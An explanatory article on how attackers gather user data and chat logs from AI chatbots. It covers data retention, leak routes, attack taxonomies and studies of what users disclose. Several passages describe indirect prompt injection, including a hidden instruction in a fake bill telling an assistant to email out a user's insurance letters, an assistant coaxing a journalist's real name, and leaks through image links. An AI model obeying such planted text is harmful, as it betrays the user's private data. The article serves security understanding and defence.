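# Why and how attackers gather user data, chat logs and other sensitive information from AI chatbots

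## Where a chatbot keeps user data and how the data can leave

An AI chatbot answers a person's messages with text from a large language model, a statistical system that predicts which words are likely to follow the words it has received. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of what six American developers do with their users' chats. People share contracts, symptoms and tax forms with these chatbots, and the companies store most of what they share.

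Some attackers want a chatbot to do something harmful, such as write malicious software, while others want to obtain data through or from the AI system. The second aim is called information gathering, and it is distinct from trying to change the system's output or stop it from working. Attackers usually want the data for a further purpose, such as resale, account takeover, extortion or surveillance. The data an attacker can get depends on where it is stored, and a single message leaves copies in more places than the chat window shows.

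### The path of one message

Suppose a woman opens ChatGPT in her browser on a free account, attaches a PDF of a hospital bill and asks whether she owes the full amount. The PDF contains her name, address, insurance number and treatment codes.

All of this is readable text on her own laptop. It can be read by anyone using the unlocked machine, malicious software, a browser extension with permission to read web pages, and any script that runs inside the page, including third-party trackers (other companies' analytics or advertising code). The browser also holds a session cookie, a small file that shows the server she has logged in. Until it expires or she logs out, someone who copies it may get into the account without the password.

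The browser encrypts the message and sends it to the web application, the software on the company's servers that manages accounts, pages and chat history. Encryption stops people on the network in between from reading the message, but the company's servers have to decrypt it to answer it, and sometimes a subcontractor decrypts it first. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, one such subcontractor, the network company Cloudflare, decrypts the requests that business customers send to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses. The web application also records details about the message, which for OpenAI include the IP address, the browser and device, the time and the general area, according to the May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*. The same policy allows OpenAI to pass personal data to hosting companies, customer-service firms, web-analytics services and other vendors working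 on its instructions.

OpenAI runs its own models, so the woman's message stays under one company's terms. Many smaller chatbots rent a model from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and answers requests for others. Some also use a router, a service that passes each user's request to one of several inference providers. If the woman had asked a small medical-billing app instead, three companies might have handled her bill, each with its own logs and terms, and she would probably have known the name of only one of them.

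An inference provider usually keeps a copy of the data it processes for a while to check for abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests, for up to 30 days. These logs may contain both prompts and replies. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic also promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer to comply with the law or enforce its usage rules.

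Business customers can often get zero data retention, a setting or contract term under which a provider promises not to store prompts and replies. But even under zero data retention, some functions on OpenAI's platform, including stored conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections, can keep content until the customer deletes it. An image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material is kept for human review. Anything the model sends to an outside tool falls under the tool owner's terms. Customers also have little way to check whether a provider, or a router that forwards requests to it, has kept its promise.

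Before the model runs, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it writes a reply. For the hospital bill, the context contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, normally hidden from the user), any notes from memory, the earlier turns, the text of the PDF and the question. The model does not learn from the exchange as it answers, so the application must send the conversation again with her next message for the model to still have the bill. Some data can remain on the machine after the reply. For API requests, OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to save computation.

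The reply returns through the same systems as the question, so everyone who could read the question can also read the reply. It often repeats the sensitive parts of the question and adds conclusions, such as which illness the treatment codes indicate.

The chat log is the stored record of a conversation, including its prompts, replies, title, time, attached files and account identifiers. OpenAI keeps it until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it longer for security or legal reasons or has already removed its link to the account. ChatGPT may save attached files, such as a PDF bill, separately in a library, where they remain after the chat is deleted if the checkbox for deleting them with it is unchecked or doesn't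 appear.

Several groups of people may be able to read a user's chat log. Administrators can read the logs on an employer's account. OpenAI may give data to authorities when the law requires it, or when it decides, at its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. Human reviewers also read some chats to improve the models. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user from the chats they received.

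The service may make two more copies of her data. Memory stores facts that the service carries from one chat to the next, so a note that she is disputing a hospital bill might turn up in a context weeks later. The note lasts until she removes it, and ChatGPT has separate delete controls for saved memories and chats. Unless she opts out, OpenAI may also use her prompts and uploads to train later models, which have no deletion date.

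### The kinds of data held

Account details tie the rest of the data to a person. OpenAI collects names, contact details, login credentials, dates of birth and payment information. If a user connects their phone's address book, OpenAI also uploads details of contacts who have never used the service. Prompts and replies make up most of the log. A list of conversation titles ("Hospital bill dispute", "Letter to my landlord") is a fair summary of someone's year and takes seconds to read. Uploaded files, such as a hospital bill, tend to hold more information than the user was asking about.

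A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another account, such as email or cloud files. With one switched on, the assistant can reach data the user never typed into the chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (March 2026) and its accompanying Q&A, Gemini can draw on emails, files, calendar events, photos and videos from connected apps, and on a phone it may collect call and message logs, contacts and screen content. Disconnecting an app does not delete what Gemini has already saved from it. Much of this data is about other people, who did not agree to its collection.

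Chatbot services can receive users' credentials in two ways. People paste passwords and access keys into prompts, often inside a block of code they want fixed. Assistants that browse on the user's behalf also need to be logged in to websites. Gemini's experimental agent works through a remote browser, and Google keeps data from it, including cookies with the user's website logins. Deleting this data signs the user out of every site visited that way, which suggests that a thief who stole it could get into those accounts.

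The operator also has secrets: the system prompt, internal documents it has given the assistant to search, and the keys its software uses to access the paid model and the operator's databases. A stolen database key can be worth more to an attacker than any single conversation because it may give access to all of them.

### Retention and training policies

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. They classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, with no periodic deletion. They also wrote that all six seem to keep some chat data without a time limit, mainly for safety investigations. Only Microsoft described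 removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The companies typically do not train on business customers' chats unless those customers opt in.

The study relies on what companies disclose, and they often change the wording. The table lists the 2026 consumer terms of three services, taken from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and from OpenAI and Google.

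| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Private modes | Temporary chat: up to 30 days, no training | Temporary chat or "Keep Activity" off: 72 hours, no training unless the user sends feedback | Incognito chat: no training |
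| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | If the setting is on; de-identified copies for up to five years |
| Chats flagged for rule-breaking | Possibly longer, no fixed term | Possibly longer, no fixed term | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven |

Users can easily miss that sending feedback may let a company keep their chats even when they have turned saving off. If a Gemini user with "Keep Activity" off reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats with the report, including uploads and data from connected apps. If its staff review any of this data, Google may keep that data for three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

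Claude's five-year retention period dates from August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to make a selection by October 8 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), who tracks such documents for Open Terms Archive, described the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for users who accept pop-ups without reading them.

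Opting out of training only takes effect from that point on. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide to the settings of the large chatbots, warns that switching training off does not erase what a user has already shared. Anthropic confirms that a Claude chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy of April 30, 2026 was the first in which the company stated outright that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners. Under the May version, OpenAI shares only "limited information" with these partners and personalises ads on the Free and Go plans.

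In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to zero data retention for business customers. In June Anthropic began to require that prompts and replies on its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had contracted for no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Staff cannot read the stored text by default, and a log they cannot alter records every access. In August OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero retention to eligible customers, and it previewed a system for detecting misuse across related requests. The system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios's *OpenAI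 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By November Anthropic was letting enterprise customers keep the prompts and responses on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

Stored chat logs can be stolen or demanded, and a court order can override a company's promise to delete them. In 2025 *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, obtained an order that made the company retain consumer chats and API content, including chats that users had deleted. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI said in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it would still hold some user data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team could access. The order did not affect customers with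 zero data retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. To look up a customer in a database, a programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name. The database treats whatever goes into the slot as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such slot, so the system prompt, the user's question and the text of an uploaded PDF all reach it as one sequence of words and word fragments, and it computes what should come next from the whole sequence.

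Developers put markers between the parts of the model's input and train models to give the operator's and the user's instructions more weight than a sentence in an attachment. This makes the model less likely to obey the sentence, but an attacker can keep rewording it until some version gets through. A blanket rule against obeying documents would make the assistant much less useful, because someone who attaches a form and asks for help filling it in wants the model to follow the directions printed on it.

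Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in a page, email or file, which the model reads and follows as if the user had given them. For example, the hospital bill could be a fake from a fraudster, with an instruction in white text on a white background to search the woman's email for insurance letters and send their contents to an outside address. The fraudster doesn't need access to the chatbot, because the woman unknowingly gives it the instruction when she asks about the bill.

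Indirect prompt injection can leak user data only if the context contains or gives access to something private and the assistant has some way to send it out. Without a connector, an attacker can get little beyond the current chat and whatever memory adds to it, but an email connector can also give them access to the user's mailbox. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists indirect prompt injection among the ways of compromising privacy.

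### Where the data can leave

Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker controls. Exposure means leaving data open to outsiders, whether or not anyone is known to have taken it.

The simplest way for data to leave is through the user's device. Malicious software or a dishonest browser extension can copy the conversation after the browser has decrypted it, and the provider's security measures can't prevent this. Data can also leave through the web page. A tracker may send its owner the page's title or address, and a link that makes a chat public may spread further than the user intended. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after complaints. Gemini users can build and share small apps, and an app's creator can see and save anything other people enter in it.

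Attackers who use indirect prompt injection get data out through the model's output and tools. An assistant that can send email or fill in web forms can send data to an attacker directly. An assistant that only writes text may also leak data if the application displays images from the web. It can write an image address that contains private text, and the browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. Operators can close the obvious routes by blocking images from unknown servers and asking the user to confirm before anything is sent, though this makes the assistant less convenient to use.

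Encryption hides the text of a chat as it crosses the network, but not the size and timing of the packets, which can reveal something about the content. The provider's servers hold all users' logs. An attacker who breaks into those servers, a router, or a vendor with access can get user data without tricking a model, and so can anyone who finds an unsecured database.

Of the ways data can leave a chatbot, leakage through the trained model is the slowest and the hardest to block. A model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them to someone who prompts it in the right way. If a user's hospital bill were among those passages, deleting the chat would not remove it from the model. The company would have to retrain the model or filter its output.

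## How taxonomies classify what attackers want

All the recent lists of attacks on AI systems include stealing user data, but their definitions of it differ. A fake login page that steals a chatbot user's password counts as fraud in one well-known list, as abuse in another, and as a violation of integrity in the next edition of that second list. The lists also serve different purposes. Some present researchers' descriptions of a new kind of attack, some set terms for a standards institute, and some tell developers what to repair first.

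### Greshake and colleagues' six threats

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and sorted the resulting threats into six classes. Information gathering means taking data from the user. Fraud covers scams, such as a search assistant recommending a phishing site (a copy of a real site built to collect passwords). Intrusion means gaining a foothold in the victim's assistant or the systems behind it. Malware means spreading malicious links or passing the injected instructions from one assistant to the next. Manipulated content covers false summaries and hidden sources, and attacks on availability make the assistant slow or useless. The researchers adapted these classes from older lists of cyber threats. They sorted by threat rather than by technique because they expected techniques to change as models improved.

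Greshake and colleagues list credentials, personal information and users' chat sessions under information gathering. An attacker might have the assistant persuade the user to reveal information, or might send the data out through a side channel, such as a web search that leads to a request to the attacker's server. An assistant that handles email can send the data out itself, without having to persuade the user. Greshake and colleagues thought attackers might gather this information for money, and possibly for surveillance.

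Their main example is surveillance by a government that wants to identify a whistle-blower or journalists working on a sensitive subject. The government plants instructions on a page that such people are likely to visit, and the assistant then coaxes the reader into revealing their real name. The researchers tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, playing the user themselves. A real name may be all this attacker needs, though it is worth very little to someone who sells data in bulk.

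Information gathering and fraud overlap. In another test, the researchers had Bing Chat tell the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. They classified this as fraud, although the attacker gets a login, and they noted that the attacker could extract the login the same way as the journalist's name. Anyone using these classes to count credential thefts would have to check both.

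The six classes cover what the researchers thought possible. They tested examples on commercial assistants and on their own applications, which held made-up data, but did not look for criminals or governments using such attacks.

An older scheme by Perez and Ribeiro, whose work Greshake and colleagues build on, has only two classes: goal hijacking, which makes a model drop the operator's task and do the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the operator's instructions. The scheme distinguishes changing behaviour from taking information, but it doesn't cover the theft of user data because it assumes the attacker is the user. Attackers could get other people's data only once they could plant instructions in what someone else's assistant reads.

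### NIST's two editions

NIST drew heavily on Greshake and colleagues for the 2023 edition of its taxonomy, which came out in January 2024. In that edition, Vassilev and colleagues sorted attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy, or abuse the system by repurposing it for the attacker's own ends. They moved fraud and malware into abuse and split manipulated content between abuse and integrity.

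For indirect prompt injection, they divided privacy compromises into "information gathering" and "unauthorized disclosure". Information gathering kept roughly its old meaning and explicitly included leaking users' chat histories. Unauthorized disclosure concerns models that companies have built into their own systems, where an attacker who gets into the model can also reach private user data. Its examples, such as misused software requests and malicious code suggestions, come from Greshake and colleagues' intrusion class. The distinction is hard to apply because some attacks, such as making an assistant forward a user's mailbox to a stranger, seem to fit both categories.

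In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues kept availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, and replaced abuse with a narrower goal, misuse enablement. It covers only attempts to get around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used, for example to obtain harmful text. They now classify sending users to fake login pages as an integrity violation, so a reader who looks only under privacy compromise will miss this way of collecting passwords.

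In the taxonomy, a privacy compromise is an attempt to get "unauthorized access" to restricted or proprietary information held in a generative AI system. That information includes the model's training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training), as well as sensitive information the model can reach, such as a company's document collection. Security specialists would normally call this confidentiality, but according to the paper, researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" for both. The class therefore covers a firm's secret model as well as a patient's hospital bill.

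"Information gathering" is no longer a heading in 2025. Two new entries under indirect prompt injection do its work:

- *Compromising connected resources* covers private data that the assistant can already reach. The examples are an email assistant that forwards messages to the attacker, and a chatbot that sends out a user's uploaded files.
- *Leaking information from user interactions* covers data that comes out in conversation. The example is the test in which the assistant persuades the user to reveal their name.

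For the woman with the hospital bill, the PDF she uploaded would fall under connected resources, and anything the assistant then persuaded her to reveal would fall under user interactions. The paper also describes gathering information about a user as a mix of integrity and privacy attacks, because the assistant has to misbehave before it can leak that information.

The 2025 taxonomy has no separate entry for chat logs, and its discussion of indirect prompt injection no longer mentions chat histories. A hidden instruction that sends out the current conversation fits under user interactions. Copying a million stored logs from the provider's servers falls outside the taxonomy, which leaves attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible, but it means that the largest possible theft of chats may not count as an attack on AI.

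### OWASP's ranked list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. The entry closest to information gathering, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, covers personal details, financial and health records, business data, credentials, legal documents, and a model's training methods and source code.

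The entry describes a weakness, and only one of its three scenarios has an attacker, who gets past input filters to extract data. In another, a user receives a stranger's personal data because the operator failed to remove it. In the third, careless selection of training data causes the leak. All three are the same kind of problem for a developer and call for some of the same repairs, but a reader who wants to know what attackers are after has to separate the theft from the accidents.

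The third edition of OWASP's list came out in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts worked on it and that the research drew on thousands of real incidents. Sensitive information disclosure stayed second, and its definition now covers a system that exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data "through an unauthorized channel", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but counts would also be low if attackers mostly used easier routes.

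OWASP found that practitioners' worries about sensitive information disclosure closely matched recorded incidents. This is weak evidence about attackers because the typical case, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, starts with users accidentally entering sensitive data that the system later shows to other users.

### HiddenLayer's objectives

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, keeps a taxonomy of adversarial prompts, meaning text written to make a model misbehave. The first version had a flat list of nine objectives, including data leakage, toxic output and evading filters. Lu (2026) explains in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* that this list mixed what attackers wanted with the damage they caused and the methods they used. For instance, attackers usually evade a filter to achieve another goal.

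The June 2026 version keeps these apart. At the top are three kinds of impact, which correspond to the traditional security headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Below them are the attacker's objectives, and the company lists techniques separately. Confidentiality has the finest divisions of any of these schemes:

- exposure of the system prompt, or of internal policies and tool descriptions
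- theft of user data
- leaks from one user or customer organisation to another
- leaks from the document collections that a model searches
- leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys
- extraction of training data, of the model itself or of protected content

A leaked chat log would count as theft of user data if an attacker tricked the assistant into sending it out, and as a leak between users if the assistant showed it to another customer. Like NIST's taxonomy, this one leaves out most ordinary break-ins, because it covers only attacks that work through a prompt.

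| Scheme | What it sorts | Main classes | Theft of user data | Leaked chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro | Attacks by a user on an application | Goal hijacking, prompt leaking | No class | No class |
| Greshake and colleagues | Threats from indirect prompt injection | Information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content, availability | Information gathering; fraud if a scam obtains it | Information gathering |
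| Vassilev and colleagues, 2023 edition | Attackers' goals | Availability, integrity, privacy, abuse | Privacy; abuse if a phishing site obtains it | Privacy, under information gathering |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 edition | Attackers' goals | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise, misuse enablement | Privacy; integrity if a fake login page obtains it | No separate entry; theft from servers is out of scope |
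| OWASP | Weaknesses in applications | Ten ranked risks | Sensitive information disclosure, with or without an attacker | Same entry |
| Lu | Objectives of adversarial prompts | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Confidentiality, under several objectives | Theft of user data, or leaks between users |

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and found that they classify attacks in incompatible ways. Some classify them by how the malicious text reaches the model, some by the attacker's goal and some by the damage. It also surveyed more than 20 public collections of such attacks and found that none used a standard set of categories, so nobody can simply add up the collections to learn what share of attacks seek data.

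### Aim, technique and further purpose

Separating three questions removes much of the confusion: what the attacker is trying to get, how they get it, and what they want it for. In the journalist example, the immediate aim is a name. The technique is a hidden instruction on a web page, followed by friendly questions from the assistant. The further purpose is surveillance.

Attackers can use the same technique for different goals. Vassilev and colleagues index prompt injection under all four of their attacker goals, because a hidden instruction can crash an assistant as well as steal its user's data. However, their list for privacy compromise includes both a technique, indirect prompt injection, and a result, the compromise of connected resources. They separate the attacker's capabilities more clearly. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot has "query access", and someone who can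 edit a page or document that the model will read has "resource control".

Everyday terms also mix goals with methods. Damianakis and Psounis point out that "jailbreak" describes a goal, getting a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, while "prompt injection" describes how an attack works. Knowing that a chatbot "suffered a prompt injection" is therefore not enough to tell whether the attacker wanted data.

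The same stolen data can also serve different purposes. Someone who gets hold of the woman's chat about her hospital bill could sell it in a batch with thousands of others, or use her insurance number for fraud. If the treatment codes show an illness she has kept private, the attacker could extort money from her. An abusive partner might want the chat for surveillance. Among other kinds of data, a session cookie is useful for taking over an account, a company's draft contract for espionage, and a system prompt for copying a product.

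An investigator can often work out the technique from the hidden text on a page or the code of a browser extension, and can get a good idea of the aim by watching which data leave and where they go. The purpose is harder to establish, and may become clear only when someone offers the data for sale, logs in with a stolen password or sends the victim a demand. Lu treats even the aim as an interpretation, because an investigator can see the prompt and the system's behaviour but can't see the attacker's intent unless the attacker reveals it.

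An experiment in which an assistant gives up a password shows that a technique works, but it can't show whether anyone outside the laboratory wants passwords from chatbots, or what they would do with them.

### A stolen system prompt

Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt is gathering information, but the victim is the operator, and the prompt may contain no user data. NIST classifies this under privacy, although Vassilev and colleagues describe system prompts as commercial secrets. They cite research in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The 2023 edition applied that figure to all combinations. The technique can therefore take little effort, and an obvious purpose is to copy a product without having to design it.

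Attackers can also use a stolen prompt to help them steal something else. OWASP had a separate entry for system prompt leakage in 2025 and widened it to "hidden context exposure" in 2026. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists things the wider entry may cover, such as descriptions of the assistant's tools, its users' roles and permissions, and its internal rules. An attacker who knows which tools an assistant has can write a much more precise instruction for misusing them.

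Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a filter for such probing, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But his description fits Akamai's research on more than 170 assistants, in which an assistant could refuse a direct request for sensitive data and still reveal what it was connected to. If the system prompt also contains a database key, an attacker who steals the prompt may be able to steal every user's chats.

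This case is easy to classify once the description includes the victim. The attacker wants the operator's data, and might want it in order to copy the product or reach the users. Calling this a theft of user data before the attacker has reached the users would exaggerate what they have lost.

### A stolen cloud key

Suppose a thief finds a company's cloud key, a secret code that lets software use paid computing services, and runs AI models at the company's expense. Taking the key is information gathering, and if the thief got it from a chatbot, it falls under the objective for leaks of secrets in HiddenLayer's scheme.

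A thief who runs the models wants computing power, and may learn nothing about anyone. HiddenLayer lists "denial of wallet", an attack that runs up the victim's costs, as an objective under availability. The nearest OWASP risk is unbounded consumption, which moved from tenth to sixth place in 2026. It covers disruption and unsustainable costs, but also copying a model through large numbers of requests, so it groups attackers who want to use a model with those who want to copy it.

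Using a stolen key does not obviously fit any category in NIST's taxonomy. It is ordinary unauthorized access, and it becomes misuse enablement only if the thief also gets around restrictions on what the model will do.

The same key might also open the company's stored chats. If the thief reads them, the aim has changed and the thief has taken users' data. If the thief sells cheap access to the models, the buyers' prompts would pass through the thief's own system, where the thief could record them. A report that someone has stolen a key and run up a large bill therefore leaves open whether the thief also took anyone's conversations.

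### When collection has permission

In the remaining two cases, someone collects chats with some kind of permission. In one, a chatbot's operator installs an advertising company's tracker, which sends that company details of conversations. In the other, a user installs a browser extension that copies their chats, which its developer discloses in the privacy policy. Neither case is purely hypothetical, since audits have found trackers on chatbot sites and researchers have caught extensions collecting conversations.

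In both cases the immediate aim is to get data, perhaps for advertising or resale. Neither technique needs an adversarial prompt, so both fall outside HiddenLayer's scheme. NIST's definition of a privacy compromise depends on "unauthorized access" and OWASP's on an "unauthorized channel". Neither definition specifies whose authorisation counts when the operator has agreed and the user hasn't, or when the user has agreed without noticing.

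There are good reasons not to call these collectors attackers. The operator chose the tracker and can remove it by deleting a few lines of code. If the tracker sends too much, blaming an outside attacker would obscure the operator's responsibility for letting it in. The extension's user chose to install it and could have read the policy. The term "attacker" would also become very broad without some test of whether the collector had permission. All six developers that King and colleagues studied appear to train their models on users' chats by default, and it would be odd to call each of them an attacker on its own service.

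The first reason to use the word is that users did not choose the tracker. The woman asking about her hospital bill probably doesn't know it's there. The operator can give permission for its own website, but it is much less clear that it can consent on her behalf to an advertising company learning about her illness. Some people also type information about relatives, patients or colleagues, who haven't agreed to any of this.

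Disclosure in a policy is also a weak form of permission. Suppose two extensions promise to block adverts and run identical code that copies every chat, but only one discloses the copying, deep in its privacy policy. If that disclosure counts as permission, only the other extension is an attack, even though users of both expected an ad blocker and had their chats copied. The damage can be the same too, since a buyer can use chats from either extension for extortion.

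The example of the two extensions shows that a disclosure few users will read doesn't turn covert copying into an honest service. It doesn't show that permission is irrelevant, because an extension that saves chats to a searchable archive, and discloses this on its install page, collects just as much data without deceiving anyone. A collector is an attacker if it gets the data by hiding or misrepresenting what it is doing. The ad blocker is therefore an attacker, regardless of its policy, because it copies chats covertly.

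The tracker is harder to judge because any deception may be the operator's. "Attacker" is a poor word for an advertising company that receives only what the operator set the tracker to send, even if the operator has badly wronged its users. The word fits better if the company takes more than the operator agreed to or misleads the operator about what the tracker records.

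## What people tell chatbots: studies of real conversations

Most of a stolen chat log would be dull. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and that less than 2% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection. The figures come from a study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's researchers and a Harvard economist, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. They removed names and other identifiers before classifying the messages, according to Harvard, so the study can't show how often people type such details. It also sorts messages by topic, so a request to polish an email counts as writing even if the email is about a divorce.

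Other researchers have looked for personal details in chats and found them in anywhere from 8% to over 70%, depending on whose chats they read and what they counted as personal.

### From published chats to donated histories

Early work relied on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with a free chatbot whose users agreed to share what they typed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) used a commercial tool to detect personal identifiers in samples of these chats and GPT-4 to label 5,000 of the chats by topic. It found identifiers in over 70% of queries and other sensitive content, such as drug use or sexual preferences, in almost 15%.

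The 70% figure overstates how much users reveal about themselves. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, many of the names appeared in stories and role-play, and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses. The study is more useful for showing where private data turns up. Almost half of the translation requests contained identifiers, presumably because people paste in whole documents. One hit was a real passport number, and most of the strings the detector labelled as bank account numbers were access keys for online services.

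WildChat's users also knew that others would read their chats, and nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Newer studies instead ask people to donate chats they have already had, which ChatGPT lets them export. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries for their complete histories, about 138,000 conversations in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every message, and people who checked a sample found that its labels for personal data were right 79% of the time. It found personal data in 35% of conversations. The rate was above 50% for chats about health, mental health, job searches and drafting emails. The share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from 60% to 70% early in the period covered to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o in 2024.

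Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to sort the messages into 20 categories, and it found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The typical user was about a seventh of the way through their chat history when they first revealed something personal.

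The 8% comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 100,342 ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot chats that users had made public by sharing a link. The researchers used a narrower definition, which left out religion and political opinions, and they point out that people had considered these chats suitable for sharing. Their model also missed 31 of the 100 chats that contained private data in a sample of 200 read by three experts.

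The table converts both teams' counts into rates per thousand.

| Kind of data | Messages per 1,000 in donated histories (Zaman and Garimella) | Findings per 1,000 shared chats (Mollaeefar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 87 | No separate count |
| Location | 38 | 35 |
| Money | 20 | 4 |
| Physical and mental health | 18 | 3 |
| Family and relationships | 14 | No separate count |
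| Names, contact details and other identifiers | 7 | 15 for names, 8 for contact details |
| Passwords, keys and other credentials | 6 | 2 |
| Criminal records | 1 | No separate count |

The donors sent about six messages per conversation, so the gap for health and money is wider than it looks. People probably avoid sharing links to chats on these subjects. The location figures are closer partly because Mollaeefar and colleagues' model often flagged city names that the experts considered harmless. The rate for identifiers in donated histories is probably too low, because software replaced many names and phone numbers before the researchers saw the text.

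### Health, money, work and passwords

Health is the best-studied subject. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same four-country donation of chat histories. Much of this information was not very sensitive. About 40% of the conversations containing it mainly gave an age, gender or occupation as background to a question, and another quarter were about diet, exercise or sleep. But about 3,100 conversations revealed a condition that carries stigma, such as a mental illness, HIV or drug use. Slightly more named a hospital or doctor, and 632 contained a direct identifier such as a medical record number.

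Microsoft researchers found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations. In nearly one in five, people asked about personal symptoms, test results or conditions, and one in seven of these personal questions was about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which appears to use the same donors as Zaman and Hoque, 11% of Nigerian women's health chats were about a dependent. Someone who steals one person's log may therefore get medical details about several people, some of whom have never used a chatbot.

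Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier on about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and found that roughly 6% asked for advice on what to do in their personal lives. Of those, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. People asked about credit card debt and ways to immigrate, for example. Some said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford a professional, which would be useful for someone selling fraudulent loans to know.

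Legal trouble is rarer, or harder to count. *The Washington Post* studied 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations in English, including one in which a man wanted a letter to persuade his ex-wife to let him see their children. The conversations contained more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers, according to *ChatGPT usage*, a summary of the newspaper's analysis. Information Security Buzz reported that SafetyDetectives, a website that reviews security products, had classed nearly 60% of flagged chats as "professional consultations", on matters such as legal disputes and conflicts at work. That figure covers only chats that had already raised concern, and SafetyDetectives has a commercial interest in people worrying about their privacy. It also found full CVs with names, addresses and phone numbers, which is plausible because many people ask chatbots for help with job applications.

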